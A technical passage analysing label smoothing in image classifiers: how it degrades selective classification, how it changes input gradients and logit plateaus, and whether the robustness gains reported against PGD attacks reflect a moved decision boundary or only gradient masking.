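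Zhou and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that preserving variety within a class makes features more transferable. Logit squeezing left more within-class spread than MaxSup on the validation images but still had the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy. How much smoothing reduces accuracy also depends on how carefully the linear classifier is tuned. When they searched a wider range of settings, accuracy was 91.7% for one-hot features and 90.1% for smoothed ones. Smoothing reduced accuracy more on a collection of flower photographs, from 91.0% to 84.8%.

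They attribute the contraction to error amplification, which affects only misclassified training images. That can't be the whole cause, because Müller and colleagues also found tight clusters in networks that classified nearly all their CIFAR training images correctly.

### Traces of error in the top logit

Smoothing also affects how well the logits can be used to detect mistakes. In selective classification, a system rejects its least confident predictions, for instance by passing them to a person. Xia, Laurent and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that smoothing made such systems worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and that the effect grew with α. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image to keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below 1%.

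Their explanation starts from the difference between the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the highest logit:

α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Smoothing therefore pushes the highest logit down harder when the prediction is likely to be right. Xia and colleagues checked this on evaluation images. With smoothing, among predictions with the same top probability, the wrong ones had higher top logits than the correct ones. With one-hot training there was little difference.

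The top logit depends on both the top probability and how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. Suppose that ten logits average zero and the top probability is 0.6. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.4 equally, the top logit is 2.34. If one of them has 0.39 and the other eight share 0.01 equally, the top logit is 4.98.

Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by dividing the top logit by a norm of all the logits and using the result as the confidence score. With the ℓ2 norm, the two cases in the example score 0.95 and 0.66, so the prediction with a close competitor now counts as less certain. The method barely helped networks trained on one-hot labels.

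The harm was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted each network's 9,088 most confident predictions. These included 168 errors with one-hot training, 470 with α = 0.1 and 905 with α = 0.3. The wrong-class logits are equal on well-fitted training images, but they need not be equal on images that look different.

### From smaller logits to input gradients

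An attacker needs to know how the logits change with the image. Let W be the matrix with the class weights w_k as its rows. Since z = Wh, the chain rule gives the logit Jacobian as a product:

J_z = W · ∂h/∂x

The matrix ∂h/∂x contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every colour value. Smaller logits can come from smaller weights, smaller features or a feature map that levels off near the data, and these changes can affect J_z very differently.

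This example again uses two classes with training points at x = 1 and x = −1. The network has a single feature h(x) and a single weight w, so the logit gap is w·h(x). In the table, tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

| Network | w | h(x) | Gap at x = 1 | Derivative of the gap at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large logits | 4 | 5x | 20 | 20 |
| Smaller weight | 1 | 5x | 5 | 5 |
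| Smaller feature | 4 | 1.25x | 5 | 5 |
| Feature that levels off | 4 | 1.25 tanh(5x) | 5.00 | 0.005 |
| Feature that oscillates | 4 | 1.25x + sin(2πx) | 5 | 30.1 |

The last four networks have practically the same logits at both training points, and so the same training loss, but the derivative of the gap ranges from almost zero to more than that of the network with large logits. Guo and colleagues showed that the weights and the average features both shrink as α increases, but they did not measure ∂h/∂x. Finding out how smoothing changes ∂h/∂x requires differentiating a trained network with respect to its input.

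## Which gradients become smaller and which become larger?

Label smoothing determines the softmax probabilities at a well-fitted training image, but not how the network's features respond to the image. Those probabilities determine how much a change in the logits affects the softmax outputs and the attacker's loss. The effect is almost zero in a confident network trained on one-hot labels, but substantial in a smoothed network. The gradient of the attacker's loss can therefore be thousands of times larger after smoothing, even if the logits respond less to changes in the image. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

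### One logit Jacobian, several gradients

Every input gradient an attacker might use contains the logit Jacobian J_z. What differs is the factor that multiplies it.

| Quantity | Input gradient | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | J_z | None |
| Probabilities | (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_z | Softmax Jacobian |
| Cross-entropy loss with the one-hot label | J_zᵀ(p − e_y) | Residual |
| Margin loss | J_zᵀ(e_j − e_y) | 1 for one wrong class, −1 for the correct class |

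The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Fu and colleagues list it and cross-entropy as the two losses attackers commonly use. In the table, j is the highest-scoring wrong class.

The softmax Jacobian gives the rate at which each probability changes with each logit. Its diagonal entries are p_k(1 − p_k), and the entry for two different classes k and j is −p_k p_j. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.841 for "cat" and 0.114 for "dog", raising the "cat" logit by 0.1 increases the probability of "cat" by about 0.013 and reduces that of "dog" by about 0.010.

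The loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the correct class's probability, so the loss gradient is −1/p_y times the gradient of p_y. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions, and they are nearly the same size when p_y is close to 1. If an attack has pushed p_y down to 0.001, the loss gradient is 1,000 times as large as the probability gradient.

### The factors at a fitted training image

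At the smoothed optimum, the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The residual then has the entry −(1 − p_y) for the correct class and (1 − p_y)/(K − 1) for each wrong class. Its ℓ2 norm is:

‖p − e_y‖ = (1 − p_y)√(K/(K − 1))

The smoothed optimum has 1 − p_y = α(K − 1)/K, which gives:

‖p − e_y‖ = α√((K − 1)/K)

So the attacker's residual at a fitted image is almost equal to the smoothing strength. For ten classes and α = 0.1, it is 0.095.

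The softmax Jacobian is a matrix, so its effect depends on the direction in which the logits change. An eigenvector is a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks the change, and the eigenvalue is the factor. With equal wrong-class probabilities there are three kinds of direction:

- **Correct against rest:** the correct logit rises and all the wrong logits fall by the same amount. The eigenvalue is p_y(1 − p_y)K/(K − 1), which equals αp_y at the smoothed optimum.
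- **Among the wrong classes:** one wrong logit rises and another falls, for example, while the correct logit stays put. The eigenvalue is the probability of a single wrong class, or α/K at the optimum. There are K − 2 independent directions of this kind.
- **All together:** every logit rises by the same amount. The eigenvalue is zero, because the softmax ignores such changes.

We can check the first of these at p_y = 0.91 by raising the correct logit by 0.09 and lowering the other nine by 0.01 each, which widens every gap between the correct logit and the others by 0.1. Multiplying the eigenvalue, 0.091, by the 0.09 change in the correct logit gives a rise in p_y of about 0.0082, and multiplying p_y(1 − p_y) by 0.1 gives the same result.

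For comparison, suppose all nine logit gaps are 15 in a network trained on one-hot labels. This gap is within the span of about 20 that Fu and colleagues measured for logits without smoothing.

| | Smoothed, gap 4.51 | One-hot, gap 15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.91 | 0.9999972 | |
| Norm of the residual | 0.095 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 32,700 |
| Eigenvalue, correct against rest | 0.091 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 29,700 |
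| Eigenvalue, among the wrong classes | 0.010 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 32,700 |

At the smoothed optimum, the larger of the two nonzero eigenvalues is 9.1 times the smaller. In general the ratio is Kp_y, which is also the condition number that Guo and colleagues derived in their model of the last layer.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, reached a similar contrast while studying sudden jumps in the training loss. The softmax Jacobian is also the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, so it measures how sharply the loss curves. They add up its eigenvalues, which gives 1 − Σ_k p_k². Under one-hot labels this sum tends to zero as training continues. At the smoothed optimum it stays at:

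s(2 − s − s/(K − 1))

For s = 0.09 and ten classes, the formula gives 0.171, which matches one eigenvalue of 0.091 plus eight of 0.01. (Their paper also puts the gap at which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's residual to zero at about 16, just above the gap in the table.)

Liu, Cao and colleagues also conclude that smoothing stops the loss from becoming flat with respect to the weights, provided the Jacobian of the logits with respect to those weights does not vanish. That conclusion needs a stronger condition, because one eigenvalue of the softmax Jacobian is always zero. If changing the weights shifted all ten logits by the same amount, the probabilities would not change, however large the logit Jacobian was. The same holds for changes to the image, so a large logit Jacobian produces a large probability gradient only if the logits move relative to one another.

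### What rescaling alone would do

The simplest way for a network to shrink its gaps from 15 to 4.51 is to divide all its logits by 3.33. Every entry of J_z then shrinks to 30% of its former value, at every image. What happens to the other gradients at the fitted image follows from the ratios in the table:

| Input gradient of | Smoothed relative to one-hot |
|---|---|
| Each logit | 0.30 times |
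| The margin loss | 0.30 times |
| The correct class's probability | 8,900 times |
| The cross-entropy loss | 9,800 times |

The loss gradient grows because the residual grows 32,700 times, which far outweighs the reduction in J_z.

These ratios depend heavily on how confident the one-hot network was. If its gaps were 5 instead of 15, rescaling them to 4.51 would increase the loss gradient by a factor of only 1.4. The factor is 99 for gaps of 10 and about 1.1 million for gaps of 20. The residual is already large for images that the one-hot network classifies with low confidence. The cat photograph, with its "dog" gap of 2, has a residual norm of 0.196, twice the value at the smoothed optimum.

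The smoothing strength matters less. Starting from a gap of 15, the loss gradient grows 1,500 times with α = 0.01, 26,000 times with α = 0.5 and 14,700 times with α = 0.9. Stronger smoothing gives a larger residual but also smaller logits, and at heavy smoothing the second effect starts to outweigh the first.

Small logits therefore can't explain small loss gradients at clean images. The gradients of the logit gaps would have to be about 32,700 times smaller for the attacker's loss gradient to be no larger than in the one-hot network. Even a network whose features level off near the data may not shrink them that much. In the earlier two-class example, the feature that levels off cut the derivative of the gap from 20 to 0.005. But the gap also fell from 20 to 5, and the derivative of the loss was more than 700 times larger than in the network with large logits.

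Several arguments for the robustness of label smoothing omit this distinction. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) presents smoothing as an easy way to imitate adversarial training because it forces the classifier to produce small logit gaps. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that limiting the gaps leaves every class with a positive probability and that the resulting models are less vulnerable to changes in the image. But softmax always gives every class a positive probability, and keeping the wrong classes at α/K makes the probabilities more sensitive to a given change in the logits. Dividing all the logits by 3.33 also leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged for every image, so every adversarial example would still work. If smoothed networks are harder to fool, smoothing must do more than rescale the logits.

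### From the photograph to the decision boundary

As an attack moves the input from the clean image toward the decision boundary, where a wrong class is as probable as the correct one, the one-hot network becomes less confident and its residual grows rapidly.

Suppose that a straight line of images leads from a cat photograph to a dog photograph, both fitted training images, and that the logits change at a constant rate along it. The "cat" logit falls by M over the full line, the "dog" logit rises by M, and the other eight stay the same. The boundary lies halfway. Measured per full length of the line, the one-hot loss for "cat" rises at the rate:

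M(1 − p_cat + p_dog)

With M = 4.51 for the smoothed network and M = 15 for the one-hot network, the rates are as follows.

| Progress towards the boundary | Smoothed | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the cat photograph) | 0.45 | 0.00005 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 0.018 |
| 80% | 3.13 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 3.80 | 5.49 |
| 100% (the boundary) | 4.51 | 15 |

The smoothed network has the larger loss gradient for the first 87% of the way, and the one-hot network has the larger one after that. At the boundary, "cat" and "dog" have equal probabilities, so the formula reduces to M. The residual norms are then nearly equal, at 0.745 for the smoothed network and 0.707 for the one-hot network. The loss gradients therefore differ mainly because of the logit Jacobian, and the smoothed network's gradient is 30% as large as the one-hot network's.

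The gradient can therefore be larger or smaller with smoothing than without it, depending on where it is measured. The average over a test set can also be larger or smaller, because a few images close to the decision boundary can dominate it for a network trained on one-hot labels. That network's gradients are several hundred thousand times larger at those images than at its most confident ones.

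The constant rate is a simplification. The total change along the line is still 4.51, so if a smoothed network's logits hardly change near the two photographs, they must change faster somewhere in between.

### Attacking with the smoothed label

All the loss gradients so far use the one-hot label. Someone who reuses the training loss for the attack would get a different gradient:

∇ₓL_smooth = J_zᵀ(p − q)

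At the smoothed optimum, the probabilities p equal the target q, so this gradient is zero whatever J_z is. The attack therefore has no direction to follow at its starting point, even though the network may be very easy to fool.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, split the residual of a softened label into the one-hot residual and a constant. For uniform smoothing, with u as the vector whose entries are all 1/K, the split is:

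p − q = (p − e_y) + α(e_y − u)

The constant part has norm α√((K − 1)/K). At the optimum, the one-hot residual has the same norm and points in the opposite direction, so the two cancel.

Once the gaps exceed the optimum, the constant part becomes the larger of the two and the gradient reverses. An attack normally raises the loss, but above the optimal gap the smoothed loss rises when the network becomes more confident in the right answer. The table shows the correct class's entry in each residual for ten classes, α = 0.1 and nine equal gaps. A negative entry means the attack lowers the correct logit, as intended.

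| Gap | One-hot label | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.142 | −0.052 |
| 4.51 | −0.090 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.057 | +0.033 |
| 8 | −0.003 | +0.087 |

At a gap of 8, the smoothed label gives a residual nearly 30 times larger than the one-hot label does, but a small step along the smoothed-label gradient makes the image harder to misclassify. An attacker who maximizes the wrong loss therefore can't judge how useful a gradient is from its size.

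This mistake is easy to make because the smoothing is often built into the loss function and stays on when someone reuses that function for an attack. But it doesn't explain the 75% accuracy under PGD that Fu and colleagues reported, because they define both of their attack losses with the one-hot label.

### A lower bound that concerns training

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also derive a lower bound under label smoothing, for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the features at a given layer. This could easily be mistaken for a statement about gradient-based attacks, but they study this gradient to learn how training shapes the features in a network split between a user's device and a cloud server. The device computes the first layers and sends the resulting features to the server, and an attacker tries to reconstruct the original image from them.

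Let J_ℓ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to those features. The paper uses the second smoothing convention, with 1 − s on the correct class. The proof has two steps. First, the total wrong-class probability, 1 − p_y, differs from its target s by s − (1 − p_y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the residual is smallest when the wrong classes share this difference equally, which gives:

‖p − q‖ ≥ |s − (1 − p_y)| · √(K/(K − 1))

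Second, multiplying by J_ℓᵀ can shrink a vector only so much. The limit is the smallest nonzero singular value of J_ℓ, written σ_min, as long as the vector has no component that the matrix removes altogether. A factor κ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the residual's length that survives. For an image that is more confident than its target, meaning p_y > 1 − s, the result is:

‖J_ℓᵀ(p − q)‖ ≥ σ_min · κ · (s − (1 − p_y)) · √(K/(K − 1))

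With one-hot labels, the training gradient instead has an upper bound of √2(1 − p_y) times the largest singular value, so it approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the correct label. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that smoothing can keep the features changing late in training, when they would barely change with one-hot labels.

The residual in this bound is p − q, whereas an attacker with the one-hot label has p − e_y. If the wrong classes are equally probable, the two change in opposite ways. For ten classes and s = 0.09 (α = 0.1), their norms are:

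| Total wrong-class probability | Training residual, p − q | Attacker's residual, p − e_y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 0.06 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.09 (the smoothed optimum) | 0 | 0.095 |

The bound is therefore strongest at an image where the attacker's loss gradient vanishes, and it drops to zero at the optimum, where the attacker's residual is 0.095. Liu, Zhu and colleagues state that smoothing does not keep the training gradient above zero at the optimum.

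The bound also covers only part of training. A network starts out unsure of every image, so its confidence on an image exceeds the target only if training overshoots. This can happen, but the bound does not show how often.

The paper's reconstruction experiments fit the idea that smoothing draws the features of each class together. At block 50 of a 152-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of the reconstructed test images was 0.057 with one-hot labels and 0.076 with s = 0.3. At block 40, where the features still held much more detail about the individual image, smoothing made the reconstructions slightly better. These errors measure how much of the image an attacker can recover from the features, not how easily a small change to the image alters the predicted class.

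The same algebra would hold if the "features" were the image itself, with J_z in place of J_ℓ. But σ_min would then depend on J_z, and the proof does not rule out it being very small. If the logits flatten around a training image, the lower bound and the attacker's gradient both shrink in proportion, however large the residual.

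## Why can the logits flatten around the data, and does that move the decision boundary?

The smoothed loss is lowest when every training image of a class has the same logit gaps. A network can approach this by keeping its logits nearly constant around the training images and changing them quickly between them. The logit gradients at these images are then small, but the decision boundary may be no further away than before. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

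### Plateaus and steps

With one-hot labels, two cat photographs can have "cat"–"dog" logit gaps of 12 and 18. With label smoothing, ten classes and α = 0.1, both gaps would ideally equal M* = 4.51, so the average slope of the gap along the straight line between the photographs would be zero. The gap may still rise and fall along that line, or it may stay level, forming a plateau that contains both images.

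A linear classifier can't form such a plateau. If a linear function of 3,072 inputs has the same value at 3,073 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane, it is constant. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a linear gap with the same value at every cat photograph would normally have that value at every dog photograph too. A deep network is nonlinear, so its gap can be flat within a class and still separate the classes.

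The gap can't be level everywhere, though, because it has to fall by 2M* between a cat photograph with a gap of M* and a dog photograph with a gap of −M*. If the two photographs are a distance D apart, the average slope is 2M*/D, or 9.0/D at α = 0.1. For a network trained on one-hot labels, with gaps of 15 and −15, the average slope is 30/D. But if the smoothed network's gap stays level for the first and last 45% of the way, it falls entirely in the middle 10%, where the average slope is 90/D. This is three times the slope of a one-hot network whose gap changes at a constant rate.

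The training loss at the two photographs also doesn't depend on where the step between them lies. A step 5% of the way from the cat photograph to the other gives the same loss as one in the middle, but an attacker starting from the cat photograph has a much shorter distance to cover.

### Why noise makes a difference

Many training methods add fresh Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every colour value each time an image is used in training. The network then has to do well on inputs close to each image, so the slope of its logits there affects the training loss.

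For small noise δ, the average loss over the cloud is approximately:

E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr(∇²ₓL)

The first-order term drops out because the noise is as likely to go one way as the other. The matrix of second derivatives has two parts:

∇²ₓL = J_zᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_z + Σ_k (p_k − q_k)∇²ₓz_k

At the smoothed optimum, p equals q and the second part is zero. In a saturated one-hot network it is close to zero for the same reason. What remains is a penalty on the logit Jacobian:

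(σ²/2) tr(J_zᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_z)

Bishop (1995) gave the classic argument that training with small input noise acts like a penalty on a network's derivatives. Here, the softmax Jacobian in the middle determines how strong the penalty is. Multiplying out the trace turns it into a sum over pairs of classes:

(σ²/2) Σ_{k<j} p_k p_j ‖∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_j‖₂²

So noise penalises the squared difference between the logit gradients of each pair of classes, weighted by the product of the two classes' probabilities. At the smoothed optimum with α = 0.1, the weight for the correct class and any wrong class is 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.0091. In a network trained on one-hot labels with logit gaps of 15, it is 0.0000003, about 30,000 times smaller. A network can lower the penalty by making the logit gradients shorter or more alike, since the penalty depends only on their differences.

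The approximation holds only while the noise changes the gaps by less than about one unit. For a one-hot classifier with a gap of 15x in the two-class problem with training points at x = 1 and x = −1, the formula predicts that noise of σ = 0.3 adds 0.000003 to the loss. The exact increase is about 0.0015, because a few noisy copies land near the decision boundary. The same noise adds about 0.02 to the loss of a smoothed classifier with a gap of 2.94x. Strong noise therefore also constrains a one-hot network, mostly through the copies near the boundary.

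For this two-class problem, we can work out exactly which function has the lowest loss when the noise has any strength. A noisy input x could have started from either training point. The probability that it came from class A, at x = 1, is:

r(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

The best prediction at x is the average of the two possible targets, weighted by r(x) and 1 − r(x). With one-hot labels, this gives a gap that is a straight line, M(x) = 2x/σ². With label smoothing, it gives:

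M(x) = ln[((1 − α)r + α/2) / ((1 − α)(1 − r) + α/2)]

The values for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 are:

| x | Gap, one-hot | Slope, one-hot | Gap, smoothed | Slope, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training point) | 8 | 8 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2.65 | 2.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 1.68 | 5.70 |
| 0 (boundary) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7.20 |

Noise produces a plateau in the logits only when the labels are smoothed. The plateau is almost level at the training point and is followed by a step nearly as steep as the one-hot line. Both classifiers have their decision boundary at x = 0, so an attacker has to move the input equally far to cross it.

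### Estimating the distance to an error

Researchers often want to judge from the gradient at an image how far away the nearest error is. Suppose that the gap M_j between the correct class and a wrong class j changes linearly around the image. An attacker who changes every colour value by ε in the most damaging direction lowers the gap by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient. The gap reaches zero when ε equals:

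ε_j = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

The smallest ε_j over all wrong classes is the estimated distance to an error. For the earlier cat photograph, the "dog" gap is 2 and the derivatives average 0.025, so the ℓ1 norm is 76.8 and the estimate is 2/76.8 ≈ 0.026, or 6.6/255.

Dividing all of a network's logits by 3.33 shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient gap to 30% of their original size, so the estimated distance to the decision boundary stays at 6.6/255. The boundary doesn't move either, because rescaling the logits never changes the predicted class.

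Goibert and Dohmatob leave the logit gap out of this formula. They state that an attack of strength ε succeeds if:

ε ≥ 1 / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

From this they conclude that label smoothing makes a network more robust by reducing the gradient gap. For the cat photograph, the threshold under their condition is 3.3/255. Dividing the logits by 3.33 would raise it to 11/255, above an attacker's limit of 8/255, without changing the network's decisions. When the logit gap is put back into the condition, a smaller gradient gap raises the estimated threshold only if the logit gap shrinks proportionally less.

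*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues) uses the correct formula, which suggests three ways to make a network harder to fool: widen the logit gap, shrink the logit gradients, or align the gradients of different classes so that an attacker can't lower the correct logit without also lowering the wrong ones. In their measurements, adversarial training shrank the logit gap, which they had expected it to widen. The estimated distance still grew because the gradient gap shrank much more. The gradients also became slightly better aligned.

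A check of the estimate compared the share of test images whose estimated distance was above ε with the share that survived an actual attack.

| Network | ε | Predicted accuracy | Measured, cross-entropy attack | Measured, margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
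| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

In the last row, the estimate closely matches the measured figures, but these are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for one-step FGSM. Under 20-step PGD, the same network had accuracies of 45.84% and 46.90%, so the estimate was about 9 percentage points too high. A linear estimate and a one-step attack both rely on the gradient at the original image, so they can agree while both missing errors that a multi-step attack finds. On MNIST, where ε is much larger, the estimate was far too low for the adversarially trained network.

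### How a plateau misleads the estimate

A simple function shows how badly the estimate can fail on a plateau. Let the gap in a problem with one input be:

M(x) = m · tanh(kx)

The boundary is at x = 0, so the true distance from an input x > 0 is x. The slope is mk/cosh²(kx), and dividing the gap by the slope gives an estimated distance of sinh(2kx)/(2k). The estimate exceeds the true distance by a factor of:

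sinh(2kx) / (2kx)

The height m has cancelled out, so making the logits smaller doesn't affect the error. Only the flatness at x matters.

| kx | Gap as a share of m | Estimated distance ÷ true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 76.2% | 1.81 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 6.82 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 33.6 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 1,101 |

At kx = 3, an image 4/255 from the boundary would appear to be 134/255 away, more than half the full brightness range. The last row corresponds to the earlier example of a feature that levels off. With its gap of 5.00 and slope of 0.005, the boundary would appear to be about 1,100 units away, although it is actually one unit away.

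The estimated distance to the decision boundary can therefore grow after label smoothing because the boundary moved away from the images or because the logits flattened around them.

### Smoothing with and without noise on MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues measured both parts of the estimate on MNIST test images, with α = 0.75 and noise of σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Label smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap, but it shrank the logit gap so much that the estimated distance fell slightly. This is close to the effect of simply rescaling the logits. Noise alone mainly widened the logit gap and also reduced the gradient gap a little.

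With label smoothing and noise together, the gradient gap fell sharply and the estimated distance rose. The logit gradients became shorter and better aligned, and both effects grew with α. The noise penalty derived above predicts this result, since it acts on the differences between logit gradients and is strong only if the softmax is unsaturated. Logit squeezing with noise also shortened the gradients and widened the logit gap, but it did not improve the gradients' alignment overall.

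Combining noise with label smoothing also left about 400 of the 1,024 features in the network's last hidden layer essentially inactive, as adversarial training did. Inactive features contribute nothing to the logit Jacobian, so this is one way logits can become less sensitive to the input.

They then attacked the networks with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. The table gives the lower of the results for the cross-entropy and margin losses, along with accuracy on PGD examples transferred from an ordinary network. Every network except the adversarially trained one was trained for 400,000 steps.

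| α | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 99.09% | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 99.36% | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.39% | 15.59% | 63.73% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.40% | 70.97% | 85.38% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.20% | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 99.37% | 0.00% | 21.26% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 99.23% | 78.35% | 88.83% |
| Adversarial training | | 98.8% | 93.20% | 96.81% |

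Without noise, smoothing gave no protection against white-box PGD, and accuracy was 0.00% even at α = 0.95. With noise of σ = 0.5, smoothing at α = 0.2 raised white-box accuracy from 11% to 77%. But it barely changed accuracy on transferred examples, from 89.44% to 89.50%.

This pattern raises doubts about whether smoothing moved the decision boundary. The transferred examples were made on another network, so flat logits in the attacked network could not have weakened them. If smoothing had pushed the boundary away in most directions, these examples should have fooled the smoothed network less often. The evidence is not conclusive, because the network may have become more robust only in the directions a white-box attacker would use.

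The noise moves an image only a small part of the way to a white-box adversarial example. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it only 0.5 along that direction. If the boundary were flat and two standard deviations away, at a distance of 1.0, the network would classify about 98% of the noisy copies correctly, even though the attacker could easily reach the boundary.

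Shafahi and colleagues describe a similar limitation. They found that smoothing worked best against FGSM when combined with weak noise, while stronger noise helped more against iterative attacks and attacks that first take a random step out of the flattened region. Their explanation is that training enforces small gradients only on images like those in the training set, and that stronger noise keeps gradients small further from those images.

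### The comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues made a much stronger claim for CIFAR-10, reporting that networks trained with logit squeezing and label smoothing reached about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. The individual results show that only logit squeezing had this advantage. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, a random start and ε = 8/255, and the noise levels are in brightness steps out of 255.

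| Training method | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.95 | 20 | 92.88% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.8 | 30 | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Logit squeezing | 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Logit squeezing | 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

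An attacker can choose whichever loss works better, so the lower of the two accuracies is the relevant one. By that measure, the best smoothed network in the table had 42.96% accuracy, below the adversarially trained network's 45.84%. In the second row, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin loss reduced accuracy from 53.93% to 40.68%.

The smoothed networks were also much more accurate under a single-step attack than under PGD, which takes multiple steps. With α = 0.95 and σ = 20, the lower of the two FGSM accuracies was 74.51%, while accuracy under PGD was 41.29%. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy fell only from 55.57% to 45.84%. We would expect a large gap between the two attacks if the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the logits a short distance away.

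When Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, even the logit-squeezed network with σ = 30 became less accurate, dropping from 49.73% to 40.94%. They acknowledged that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks, but they still saw advantages in its clean accuracy, faster training and resistance to transferred attacks.

The paper was submitted to ICLR 2019 and later withdrawn. In a personal blog post, *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Li (2020) reports that reviewers had presented evidence that gradient masking might explain the results. Li considers the reviews unfair and overconfident, and complains that one reviewer ignored the paper's main analysis, but also points out that this analysis relies on a linear approximation that only works for small perturbations. Li's account is second-hand, but the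 difference between one-step and iterative attacks in the paper's own results gives the reviewers' concern some support.

### Could smoothing move the boundary itself?

Smoothing might still produce a better boundary for reasons unrelated to flat logits. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that the extra penalty on very confident predictions discourages placing a boundary where there is a lot of data. They therefore expect the boundary to end up closer to the middle between the classes, much as in a support vector machine, which maximises the distance between its boundary and the nearest training points.

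They illustrate this with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, where feature j of an input follows a normal distribution with mean yμ_j and standard deviation s_j. The linear classifier with the best clean accuracy gives each feature a weight proportional to μ_j/s_j². They prove that the best weights under an attack of size ε are instead proportional to:

sign(μ_j) · max(0, |μ_j| − ε) / s_j²

An attacker can cancel up to ε of each feature's mean, so a robust classifier puts less weight on features with small means and no weight on those with means below ε.

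In Goibert and Dohmatob's experiment, each feature's mean equals its variance, so the best classifier for clean data weights all features equally. Under an attack of size 0.2, the ideal weight is 0.8 for a feature with a mean of 1 and 0.2 for one with a mean of 0.25. Classifiers trained with adversarial label smoothing shifted weight toward the more informative features. They were more accurate under attack than the best classifier for clean data, especially at small smoothing strengths, and had similar accuracy on clean data.

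The smoothed loss does not explain this result. Let m = y·wᵀx, which is positive when the classifier is right. With two classes, the one-hot loss, the standard smoothed loss and the adversarially smoothed loss all depend on the input only through m. Call any of them ℓ(m), and let S be the diagonal matrix of the variances s_j². For normally distributed features, the average loss has its minimum where:

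E[ℓ′(m)]μ + E[ℓ″(m)]Sw = 0

Both averages are single numbers, so w_j is proportional to μ_j/s_j² under any of these losses. Label smoothing changes the length of w but not its direction, and the decision boundary depends only on the direction. This agrees with the proof by Beck and colleagues that penalties on the logits mainly set the size of a linear classifier's weights when the data are Gaussian.

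The improvement that Goibert and Dohmatob measured must therefore have come from a limited training sample or from incomplete training. Incomplete training is a plausible cause because, if the weights start near zero, the first training steps are proportional to μ_j, which favours the informative features. A fair test would compare the smoothed classifier with a one-hot classifier trained on the same sample for the same time, instead of with the theoretical optimum for clean data.

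Fu and colleagues suggest a different way smoothing could affect the boundary. They sketch the correct logit and one wrong logit for a classifier with a single input, with and without smoothing. The peaks and troughs lie in similar places in both cases, but the smoothed logits have a smaller range and cross at points further apart, so fewer crossings lie within the attacker's limit.

Rescaling the logits alone doesn't move the points where they cross, so the sketch assumes that their shape also changes. The strongest attack on the paper's own CIFAR-10 network fooled it on nearly every test image, so even if smoothing moved some crossings, they were still too close to the images to protect more than a tiny share of them.

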